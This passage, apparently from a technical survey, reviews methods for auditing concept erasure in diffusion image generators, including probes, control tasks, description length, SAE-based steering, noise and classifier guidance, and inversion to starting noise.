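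Concept names are also easy to read from prompt vectors. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on an intermediate layer of the text encoder. To erase a concept, the method finds the features that respond to it but not to a list of concepts to keep, and changes them before the prompt reaches the denoiser. It uses the same autoencoder to select which prompts to change. The autoencoder reconstructs each prompt's vectors with the concept's features altered, and the size of the reconstruction error separates prompts that name a target concept from those that do not. The classifier is called zero-shot because it needs no training on labelled prompts.

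Tian and colleagues tested the classifier on 50 celebrities. At the stronger settings, with a threshold that caught every target, it let through more than 95% of 10,000 harmless prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. These prompts are a better test than the 100 other celebrities, because the researchers had not trained the autoencoder on the prompts but had used the celebrities' names to choose the features. The result shows that an unedited encoder represents famous names distinctly. A model erased with ESD-x has this same encoder, so the classifier would work equally well there and could not show what the denoiser had lost.

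An edited text encoder is worth probing, but the probe needs a control for general damage. In tests by Tian and colleagues, a detector recognised none of the images of 50 celebrities after AdvUnlearn had erased them by retraining the text encoder. The detector also recognised only 2.84% of the images of 100 celebrities that the model was supposed to keep, compared with about 90% for the original model. Tian and colleagues were comparing AdvUnlearn with their own method, and erasing 50 people at once is a severe test. Still, a probe that could not find an erased celebrity in this encoder might have failed because the encoder no longer distinguished celebrities at all. The same probe should therefore also be run on names that the edit was supposed to spare.

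A more direct test is to put the original encoder back. The tester generates images from the same prompts and seeds with all four combinations of encoder and denoiser. The recovery rates below are invented, for a method that edited both parts:

| Text encoder | Denoiser | Images showing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 95% |
| Edited | Edited | 2% |
| Original | Edited | 70% |
| Edited | Original | 5% |

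With the original encoder restored, the edited denoiser draws the concept in 70% of images, so it kept most of the ability and the edited encoder caused most of the suppression. The denoiser accounts for the remaining 25 points. If the rate had stayed near 2%, the denoiser would be suppressing the concept by itself, and the tester would need to probe the denoiser.

When a method edits only the encoder, swapping the original encoder back in restores the original model, and the tester can see this by comparing the weight files without generating any images. A failed swap is harder to interpret when a method edited both parts, because a denoiser trained alongside an edited encoder may work badly with the original one. The tester should therefore also check that the mixed model still draws unrelated prompts normally.

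### Probing the denoiser with prompts or with pictures

Activations in the denoiser depend on both the prompt and the noisy latent. Probing activations produced by prompts therefore measures something different from probing activations produced by images, and either kind of probe can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model retains the concept.

In a prompt-driven probe, the erased model generates images from a matched pair of prompts, one naming a cat and the other a dog. The unchanged text encoder still produces different vectors for the two animals, so the activations may differ because the words differ. Erasure can also produce a difference. An ideal ESD model only reverses what a name adds to the prediction, so a newly trained probe would separate prompts with and without the name as well as it would in the original model, but in the erased model it would be detecting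 the model steering away from the concept.

Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous. If UCE replaces "cat" with "dog" and the tester also uses dogs as the contrast, the two prompts may produce nearly the same activations. The probe's accuracy would then fall towards chance even though the self-attention layers are unchanged. Testers should therefore use several contrast words and avoid the edit's replacement word. A prompt-driven probe mainly shows whether the denoiser still responds distinctively to the concept's name.

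The two models also generate different pictures from the same starting noise, so after a few steps their latents no longer match. The erased model's weaker response could therefore come from the difference in pictures. For cats erased with UCE, Shi and colleagues checked this by giving both models the same latent, denoising step and prompt vectors. The erased model's response to the concept was still weaker, but the most weakened features were mostly different from those found before, with an overlap of 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check thus supports the overall weakening more strongly than any claim about particular features.

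A picture-driven probe uses images instead of the concept's name. The tester collects photographs of cats and other animals, turns them into latents, adds the amount of noise for a chosen step and runs the denoiser once with an empty prompt. The probe is then trained to separate the cats from the other animals. This design tests how the model processes a cat already in the image, which is closer to the knowledge that erasure is supposed to remove. But because the input contains a cat, almost any network that distinguishes shapes and textures will preserve enough information about it to help the probe. Even a never-trained reference would represent fur and whiskers, which is why it scores 0.90 and not 0.50 in the first invented example.

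When a test's input shows part of the concept, the results can hide differences between erasure methods. Lu and colleagues gave erased models an image of the concept with part of it masked out and had them complete it. An image classifier applied to the whole image, including the supplied part, detected the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results across seven erasure methods, compared with 77.7% for the original model. When they used learned word vectors, which come without a partial picture, the same methods ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%.

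The same probe should therefore also run on the noised latent itself and on a copy of the denoiser with random weights. Chen and colleagues made a similar check by probing an attention layer of the autoencoder, which processes the latent without the denoiser. At step 5 of 15, the autoencoder probe scored 0.15 for the main object, compared with 0.84 for the denoiser probe. By step 15 it had reached 0.71, close to the denoiser probe's 0.85. Much of the object's outline can be read from the latent alone late in the process, so accuracy at low noise is weak evidence about the denoiser.

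At very high noise, probes fail on every model because no trace of the concept is left to detect. The informative range lies at intermediate noise levels, and the tester can find it by plotting probe accuracy against noise level for the original model, the erased model, the reference and the bare latent. A gap between the original model and the reference shows where training on the concept made a difference.

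### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also learn the task itself, even when the representation does not organise the information usefully. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this, using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. The control task gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

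A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe did almost no better on the real labels, but it could memorise nearly all of the control task. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by switching off random units in training, did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe.

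For image generators, the control can assign random labels to scenes instead of words. Every image of a given street, with a cat or with a dog, receives the same random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the street. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, with one random label for each position in a chain of reasoning. The tester has to score the control on images of the training scenes generated from new seeds, because nobody can predict a random label for a scene that was not in training. On held-out scenes the control would score at chance, and every probe would look selective. To calculate selectivity, the tester should measure accuracy on the real task with the same images, and report held-out accuracy separately.

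The language-model paper also shuffles the real labels among examples from the same position, which leaves the proportion of each label at that position unchanged. For images, this control shows how much a probe gains from the setting. If most cat photographs are indoors and most other animals are outdoors, a probe can score well by detecting rooms. Shuffling labels within the indoor and outdoor groups keeps that imbalance but removes the link to the animal, so any accuracy above chance comes from the setting. Matched prompts are balanced within each scene and gain little from this check, but collections of photographs usually need it.

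Selectivity assumes that a control task's random labels cannot be present in the representation, but this assumption often fails. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption about random labels. The labels follow from word identity, which a good representation preserves.

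The problem is likely to be worse in a denoiser, whose activations must encode the scene to generate it. SAE-Audit has only 20 matched prompt pairs for each concept, so a probe with 1,280 weights could easily learn 20 random labels. An edit that blurred the scenes would make the control task harder and raise selectivity without adding information about cats. Selectivity works best for choosing a probe on the original model, because differences in selectivity between the original and erased models are hard to attribute to the concept.

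### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much work a probe needs to predict the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction takes few bits and a confident mistake takes many. The total must also account for the probe itself, since otherwise a probe large enough to memorise the labels could encode any labels in few bits.

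Their online code handles this without measuring the weights. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels at full price, trains a probe on them, uses the probe to encode the next block, retrains on everything sent so far and continues to the end:

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid a_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the representation organises the concept clearly, the early probes predict well and the total is small.

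In an invented example, 320 images each have one of two labels, and the labels are sent in blocks that end at image 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The first 20 labels take 20 bits. In the later blocks, each label takes an average of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15 bits for the original model, and 0.9, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.2 bits for the erased model. The totals are 20 + 10 + 12 + 16 + 24 = 82 bits for the original and 20 + 18 + 24 + 28 + 32 = 122 bits for the erased model. The two probes are nearly equally good on the last block, so their accuracy would barely differ, but the erased model's probe needed more examples to reach that level.

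If the code length for a never-trained reference were 142 bits, the erased model's would be 20 bits shorter and the original's 60 bits shorter, for a score of one third. This score is less prone than accuracy to crowding near 100%. Both images of a matched pair should go into the same block, and each new block should contain new scenes. Otherwise, the probe can shorten the code by memorising backgrounds.

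Description length corrected a misleading accuracy result on ELMo's lowest layer. Voita and Titov's probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on random ones, but the real labels had the shorter description length, at 163 kilobits against 267. One layer up, accuracy was 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones, and the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. These description lengths come from their other version of the code, which counts the probe's weights directly, but the online code gave the same pattern. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, which reduces the need to tune the probe by hand.

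Description length also makes nonlinear probes safer to use. An edit might rearrange a concept so that a linear probe, which computes a single weighted sum, fails to detect it while a small network succeeds. But Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input. Trained on photographs, such a probe could learn to recognize cats by itself. If a nonlinear probe succeeds only with a long code, the activations did not make the concept easy to extract, and the result is poor evidence that the model retained it.

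### Measuring the information left across layers

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for unlearning in image classifiers that compares the whole network with a retrained reference. To show why such a score was needed, the researchers made a classifier "forget" one class of the CIFAR-10 image set by retraining only its last layer to imitate the original model with that class blocked. This took 6.2 seconds and did better than five published methods on a standard test of whether a model has seen particular data, but the earlier layers were unchanged and still represented the forgotten class as well as before.

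They also replaced the last layers of several unlearned models with untrained ones and trained these on 2% of the data, keeping the rest of each network frozen. A model retrained from scratch without the class reached at most 41% accuracy on that class, while models from several unlearning methods reached over 82%. The 41% measures how well a network can learn to recognise a class that played no part in training its earlier layers.

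Their information difference index adds up the same kind of comparison over the layers:

$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{erased}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{reference}};Y)\big]}{\sum_{\ell}\big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{reference}};Y)\big]}$$

$Z_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, and $Y$ indicates whether an image belongs to the data that the model should forget. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing $Z_\ell$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A value of 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. To estimate each mutual information term, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to layer $\ell$, reset the layers above it and train those layers to distinguish the images to be forgotten from the rest. The estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information.

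On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.936 and SCRUB, another unlearning method, scored −0.056, though both had nearly perfect scores for no longer recognising the class. Negative values mean that a method removed more than retraining would have, and one method reached −0.349. On the larger ImageNet dataset, where the models had to forget five classes, the order reversed, with SalUn at 0.343 and SCRUB at 0.517. The index can therefore distinguish models whose outputs look the same, but a method's score on one task does not reliably predict its score on another.

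The index would need several changes to work on image generators. A classifier runs once per image, whereas a denoiser runs at every step, so each layer would need a curve over noise levels. Stable Diffusion's U-Net also passes early activations straight to late layers, so the layers above $\ell$, once reset and retrained, would receive information that never went through layer $\ell$ unless the tester blocked those connections. Summing across layers can also hide a deficit in one layer, because extra information in another can cancel it.

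The retrained reference is the largest obstacle. Jeon and colleagues suggest that another unlearned model can replace it, but a score of 0 then means only that the two models retain similar amounts.

### Studies of erased generators

Few studies seem to have trained probing classifiers on image generators after erasure, and the nearest examples use related methods for other purposes. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains two linear probes with logistic regression, one on the text embedding and one on averaged cross-attention activations collected during denoising, to compare where the concept might be easiest to isolate. Both probes use the same prompts, with six phrasings of the concept as positives and nine concepts to keep as negatives, and the test prompts describe the concept in more varied language. This design is useful for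 comparing layers, but the experiment appears intended to help choose where to erase and does not measure what remains afterwards.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compares a new erasure method with ESD, UCE and two others, and gives two scores for how precisely each edit changed the model's internal representations. The paper presents these scores as a diagnostic to run after erasure. A precise change shows that an edit left other concepts alone, but the target could still be recoverable. Without probe results for the same erased generators and for a reference model never trained on the concept, testers have no established accuracy at which to call a concept removed, so each audit has to set its own scale.

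### Information that the model does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own probes, so they tested whether changing the activations changed the picture. They moved the outline of the main object to a new place, adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe predicted the new outline, and let the model finish. The median overlap between the intended and actual outlines was 0.69, compared with 0.46 in the baseline, so the original model was using the information that the probe had found.

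An erased model may retain information about a concept that prompts can no longer access. After ESD-x, for example, the unedited layers could still separate cats from dogs in photographs. Fine-tuning might reconnect that information to prompts, so it could still matter for someone with access to the weights.

A probe's weights are also a poor guide to how the model draws the concept. The probe can learn any difference that separates activations with the concept from those without it, including side effects such as a change in background or contrast that comes with the word "cat". When Shi and colleagues added the direction found by a linear probe to the activations of erased models, the concept returned in only 5% of images on average, far less often than with the directions they chose by other means.

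## Testing whether the denoiser can still draw the concept with its weights frozen

A probe can find information in an erased model's activations that the model never uses when it draws. A more direct test is to keep the weights frozen, change only the activations, the unfinished latent or the starting noise, and look at the resulting picture. If the erased concept, such as a cat, appears, the frozen weights can still draw it under those conditions.

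In most of these tests, the tester takes the change from the original model or from pictures of the concept, so it carries information that the erased model may have lost. The cat could then appear because the erased model kept what it needs to draw cats, or because the change supplied much of that information. Shi and colleagues therefore describe SAE-Audit as a measure of how an erased model responds to a supplied signal, and leave open how much of the concept the model retained.

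### Building a direction from the original model

SAE-Audit finds how the original model's activations respond when a prompt names the concept, identifies which part of that response the erased model has lost, and adds it back during generation. After matching the prompts and checking eligibility, the tester runs both models on both prompts of each eligible pair. The tester records activations from the prompted half of the guidance calculation, since the concept's name has no effect on the half that uses an empty prompt.

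The next step is to choose three of the denoiser's 38 blocks. Every audit runs twice, once under each of the two ranking rules from the previous section. The contrast rule divides the original model's response to the concept by its variability, and the relative rule divides it by the usual size of the activations.

For each chosen block, Shi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activation at one image position into a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

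$$z = \text{TopK}_{32}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_e(\tilde h - b_d) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the activation after rescaling each value by the original model's mean and spread. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ as close as possible to $\tilde h$. The feature list is four times as long as the activation, so a block with 1,280 values per position gets 5,120 features, of which TopK keeps the 32 largest. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in activation space.

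The training data contain only the original model's activations, so the edit cannot influence which features the autoencoder learns. The tester can then use one frozen set of features to describe both models and compare them feature by feature.

Two scores make the comparison. For each feature, let $d$ be the difference between its average value on the cat prompt and on the dog prompt. Let $\mu_N$ and $\mu_E$ be the means of $d$ in the original and the erased model, over the scenes reserved for building the test, and let $d_N$ be the individual differences in the original model. Then

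$$A = \frac{|\mu_N|}{\text{Std}(d_N)+\epsilon}, \qquad R = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_N)\,\mu_E}{|\mu_N|+\epsilon},\;0,\;1\right)$$

$A$ measures how specific the feature is to the concept. It is large when the original model's response is both strong and consistent. $R$ is the share of that response that survives erasure, limited to the range 0 to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

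Each feature's ranking score is $A(1-R)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's response to "cat" averages 0.8 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so $A = 2$. If its average response falls to 0.2 in the erased model, then $R = 0.25$ and the score is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. A second feature with the same original response, but an average of 0.76 in the erased model, has $R = 0.95$ and scores only 0.1 because the edit barely affected it.

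The ten highest-ranked features in each block, 30 in all, make up the intervention. The tester gives each of them its mean response $\mu_N$ from the original model and sets every other feature to zero, which produces a list $\pi$. While the erased model generates, its activation $h$ at that block becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot (W_d\,\pi)$$

where $\sigma$ undoes the rescaling value by value and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added vector is the same at every image position, at all 50 denoising steps and for every test prompt and seed. The autoencoder therefore supplies only a direction, and its reconstruction errors cancel out. In a check on one pairing of method and concept, Shi and colleagues degraded an autoencoder until it explained 47% of the variance in the activations instead of 78%, and recovery did not change.

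They chose the strength on separate validation scenes, trying seven values from 0.5 to 32 and keeping the one with the highest average detector score. The random control assigns the same 30 values to 30 other features and uses the same strength. The two interventions are therefore similar in size, although the tuning favours the concept direction.

### How often the concept came back

Shi and colleagues count a pairing as recovered when the concept direction beats the random one in a paired test of detector scores and also produces at least 20 percentage points more images above the strict cutoff. They tried several other interventions under the same conditions, with a frozen erased model, no picture of the concept, and one generated image per prompt and seed. The table gives average recovery rates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the 67 eligible pairings, with blocks chosen by the relative rule.

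| What the tester changes | All pairings | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in the original model | 89% | 100% | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| Nothing, in the erased model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAE-Audit direction | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's rule | 35% | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Features with the largest original response | 22% | 57% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
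| Mean difference in activations | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Direction from a linear probe | 5% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 6% |
| Direction for another concept | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

SAeUron erases a concept by turning down its features, and here the testers choose features the same way but turn them up. The mean difference method skips the autoencoder and adds the whole average change in the activations when the concept enters the prompt. That change includes everything associated with the word, which may be why the method does worse on objects than a few selected features. It does better on styles, where it brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, while the methods that select a few features recovered hardly anything but Seurat. A style affects the whole picture, so its effect on the activations may be spread over more than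 30 features.

A failed audit does not prove that a concept has been removed. SAE-Audit recovered Monet in 0% of images for all six erasure methods, but in at least some of those models the style responded to a different direction.

Of the 67 pairings, 22 met the criterion under the contrast rule and 37 under the relative rule. Forty met it under at least one rule, including 26 of the 28 pairings for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The two exceptions in the first group were cats and fire hydrants erased with ESD-u, which leaves cross-attention unchanged. Cats came back in 10% of ESD-u's images, compared with 62% to 81% for the other five methods. Still, the relative rule recovered five other concepts erased with ESD-u, including bicycles and trucks, while the contrast rule recovered none.

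A detector can accept a picture that has lost everything else in the prompt, so Shi and colleagues also checked the scene. They used CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable vectors, to measure how similar the recovered image was to the erased model's image for the same prompt and seed. A recovery counted as keeping the scene if this similarity was at least 90% of the similarity between the original model's image and the erased model's. Of the 40 recovered pairings, 31 also passed a scene criterion that again required a 20-point margin over the random direction. Six of the other nine lost the scene, four of them because repeated bicycle frames had displaced the person in the prompt. The remaining three were borderline recoveries in which most successes kept the scene. Passing the check is weak evidence that the concept is right, since all five recovered Seurat pairings passed,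 including those in which a test with a rival label had shown that the detector was responding mostly to dots.

### How far to trust the recovery rates

Shi and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. After seeing test results, they switched the direction from the median response back to the mean, and they also used test results in choosing their scene rule. The reused test scenes mentioned earlier were in the audits under the relative rule. The total of 40 also gives each pairing two chances to pass. The gap between 40% and 2% is too large for these choices to explain fully, but the rates for individual pairings are probably too high.

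Their tests on new images are smaller but more reliable, because they fixed the procedure before generating anything. In the test on cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images made with the concept direction and in none made with the random direction. Three human raters also judged a sample of images from this erased model. They recognised a cat in the scene that the prompt described in 10 of 20 images made with the concept direction and 1 of 20 made with the random direction. The raters accepted a larger share of images than the detector, whose cutoff for cats is strict.

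A pilot on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, was much less clear. It erased the English springer, a breed of dog, using Double Projections, which edits the weights with a closed-form calculation. With the concept direction, 11 of 48 images passed the detector's cutoff, compared with 8 with the random direction. Even if those 8 images had also passed with the concept direction, the difference would rest on three pairs, and three pairs would all favour the same direction by chance one time in four. The average detector scores favoured the concept direction, but the pilot covered only one concept and one erasure method, so it provides little evidence about newer generators either way.

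SAE-Audit's rule for choosing features has mixed support as well. In almost every pairing, features whose response had weakened were at least as effective as features whose response had survived, as one would expect if the edit had weakened the features that matter. But SAeUron's rule ignores how much the edit weakened a feature, and the direction it gave was nearly as good on average. On cats erased with UCE, with the same blocks and autoencoders and matched strength, SAeUron's direction gave 21 detections in 48 images, compared with 8 for SAE-Audit's own choice. The features that the edit weakened most are evidently not the same set as the features that best restore the concept.

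The tester adds one vector of at most 1,280 values to each of the three blocks, or at most 3,840 numbers in total, and uses the same vectors for every image. These vectors don't specify the cat's position or pose in a particular picture, so the erased model has to generate both from the prompt and the noise. Whole objects that reappear in new scenes are therefore fairly good evidence that later layers can still draw them.

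But a single vector can carry a lot of information, as a single word does. The direction can produce the concept even when the prompt never mentions it, so it does more than restore the link between the concept and its name. Some of the pictures showed cat fur without a cat, or painterly texture without the still life that the prompt requested. A model that had lost the concept might draw such pictures by combining parts that the direction supplied. The tester also adds the direction only to the prompted prediction, so the guidance scale multiplies its effect at every denoising step.

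### Starting from part of a picture

Lu and colleagues change the latent that the denoiser works on and leave the activations alone. They test seven erasure methods: UCE, its successor RECE, both variants of ESD, Task Vector, gradient ascent and STEREO. Gradient ascent fine-tunes the model to make images of the concept less likely. STEREO searches for prompts that still retrieve the concept, then fine-tunes the model against them. The researchers use an image classifier to evaluate the results for ten objects and a style classifier for three artistic styles.

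The inpainting test gives the denoiser the most information, because the tester masks only the center of a picture of the concept. As the previous section showed, the classifier's results on the completed picture barely differ between methods.

A better measure is the CLIP similarity between the concept's name and the filled region alone. The original model scored 29.5, UCE and ESD-x about 27, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. It isn't obvious what score would mean the concept is absent. When Lu and colleagues prompted the erased models with the concept's name, the images scored between 19.6 and 24.3, so a score of 23.9 may mean the model drew almost none of the concept in the filled region.

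In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for a prompt that names the concept, and the erased model finishes the picture. After five steps the latent still looks like noise to a person, but probes by Chen and colleagues suggest that it can already contain a rough layout. When UCE had erased Van Gogh's style, the erased model still reproduced it from a latent that the original model had denoised for only five steps. In this test, the tester supplies a complete latent of 16,384 numbers for each image. It is hard to know how much of the concept those numbers contain, and the amount changes with every additional step by the original model.

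### Changing the path of generation

Adding noise is the simplest test and needs no information from the original model. After each ordinary denoising step $D$, the tester adds random noise:

$$z_{t-1} = D(z_t) + \eta\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $\eta$ sets its amount. Lu and colleagues tried seven values of $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.85. Most evaluations of erased models use a deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise fixes the whole denoising path. If the edit only steers that path away from the concept, the added noise may still let the model reach it.

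Lu and colleagues support the idea with a proof sketch. Adding noise at every step gives generation some chance of entering a region where the latents resemble the concept. If the erased model's predictions there still contain a weak signal of the concept, the remaining steps may bring it out. This explains why noise would work on a model that retained the concept, but the proof assumes that the weak signal exists, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

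Ordinary sampling noise accounts for much of the recovery. A standard sampler that adds such noise at each step brought the concept back in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. Extra noise raised these figures to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%. A test that used only the deterministic sampler would have missed almost all of this recovery.

Lu and colleagues ran the test several times and kept the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept, which inflates the rates. Keeping the best of $n$ images supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or four bits for sixteen images, so it cannot teach the model anything about churches. But the rate becomes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. When Shi and colleagues ran a noise test on their own erased models with a single image per prompt and seed, the concept came back in 4% of cases on average and in 9% for objects.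 The two studies used different concepts and detectors, so only part of the gap between their rates comes from the number of attempts.

Classifier guidance supplies far more. The tester trains a small classifier $f$ on noisy latents to estimate whether a latent contains the concept. At every step, the gradient of its loss $\mathcal{L}$ shows how to change the latent to make the classifier more confident:

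$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}\big(f(z_t,t),\,1\big)$$

The factor $\sigma_t$ scales the change by the current noise level, and $s$ sets its strength. The classifier learned what the concept looks like from examples, and its guidance gives the generator some of that information at every step. The guidance can also steer the image towards patterns that only this classifier recognizes as the concept, so a second, independent classifier should check the finished image.

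The last test gives the model only the concept's name. Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at several erasure strengths and measured how far their average CLIP vector had moved from that of the original model's images. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew steadily as the strength increased. With the two ESD variants, it changed more abruptly and then levelled off, and varied images replaced the concept. The test gives clues about the erasure mechanism, but it cannot show that the concept is recoverable. It also requires versions of the model at several erasure strengths, which an outside auditor usually does not have.

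### Methods that pass one test and fail another

The table gives the share of images in which the classifiers found the concept. The original model reaches about 78% on the inpainting and completion tests. The last two columns come from an online summary of the published paper by Lu and colleagues. The summary's figures for the other tests match the paper's, but it has none for ESD-u.

| Method | Learned word vector | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise |
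|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 68.5% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | – | – |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
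| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

UCE and ESD-x failed every test, and with guidance and noise together they drew the concept almost as often as the original model did on the other tests. Results for the methods in the middle varied more by test. Task Vector resisted learned word vectors and the unfinished latents, but classifier guidance brought its erased concepts back in 30.2% of images. STEREO drew the concept least often when the tester only added noise, but ten denoising steps by the original model raised its rate to 21.2%.

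Even among text-based tests, the result can depend heavily on the form of the test. With RECE, adversarial prompts, which an automatic search assembles from ordinary words, recovered the erased concepts in only 7.2% of images, while learned word vectors recovered them in 58.2%. RECE's repeated edits evidently resisted a search restricted to real words much better than one that could use any vector.

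Apart from inpainting, learned word vectors were the strongest single test for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, but not for the other four methods. Lu and colleagues also found individual cases that the averages don't show. For example, with the same prompt and seed, added noise brought back a church after word vectors and adversarial prompts had both failed.

Gradient ascent appears to erase concepts most deeply of the methods in the table, but some of that apparent depth comes from general damage to the model. On prompts for unrelated concepts, the classifier recognised the requested concept in 52.2% of gradient ascent's images, compared with 52.8% for STEREO and 75.0% for UCE. A model that has become worse at drawing in general will also draw the erased concept less often under every test.

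### Working back to the starting noise

An older test takes a finished picture of the concept and looks for the starting noise that would produce it. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, argued that a properly erased model should have no probable starting noise that generates a good picture of the concept.

Their procedure runs generation backwards. The autoencoder turns a photograph, for example of a church, into a latent. Using the photograph's caption as the prompt, an inversion method then estimates, step by step, the noisier latent that the erased model would have denoised into the current one. After 50 steps, this gives a candidate for the starting noise. Generating an image from that noise shows whether the model can reproduce the photograph.

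Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, including Van Gogh, churches and nudity, and found that the erased models could still reproduce pictures of them. They measured how closely the reproductions matched the original pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio and treated 25 decibels as good quality, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Fine brushwork and brick walls were harder to reproduce than smooth surfaces.

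Reproducing a picture is weak evidence by itself. The tester has supplied all of it, and inversion can fit pictures that a model never saw in training. The argument therefore depends on whether the starting noise was probable. Normal generation draws a starting latent $z$ with $n = 16{,}384$ independent standard Gaussian values, and its negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

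Random starting noise has a negative log-likelihood of about 23,248, give or take 91. If the noise recovered by inverting church photographs falls in the same range, it is as probable as random noise by this measure.

Rusanovsky and colleagues turned the comparison into a ratio. They inverted a set $E$ of concept pictures and a reference set $R$ of ordinary photographs, and compared both with random noise $\mathcal{N}$:

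$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}$$

NLL stands for the distribution of negative log-likelihoods. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance one distribution has to shift to become the other. A ratio near 1 means the model treats concept pictures much like any others, and a high ratio means they need less probable noise. The highest ratio for any method and concept was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, while an illustration of successful erasure in the paper has a ratio of 43.02. Many erased models scored close to the original model, and a few scored below 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that concept information persists in erased models and may be impossible to erase fully.

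An ordinary likelihood does not rule out a trace of the photograph in the inverted noise. In the formula, $z$ appears only through its length, so any two starting latents of the same length are equally probable. The values of the inverted noise could form a faint copy of the photograph and still give it an ordinary length. A measure of how random their arrangement is, such as the correlation between neighbouring values, would test for this.

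The probability of a single starting latent also differs from how often the concept appears. If an erased model almost never produces a church when prompted for one, the starting latents that lead to churches must be a tiny share of all latents, even if each one is as probable as any other. Rusanovsky and colleagues partly address this by showing that one picture has many distinct starting latents, which they found by starting the search from different unrelated pictures. But many latents can still be a negligible share of a 16,384-dimensional space.

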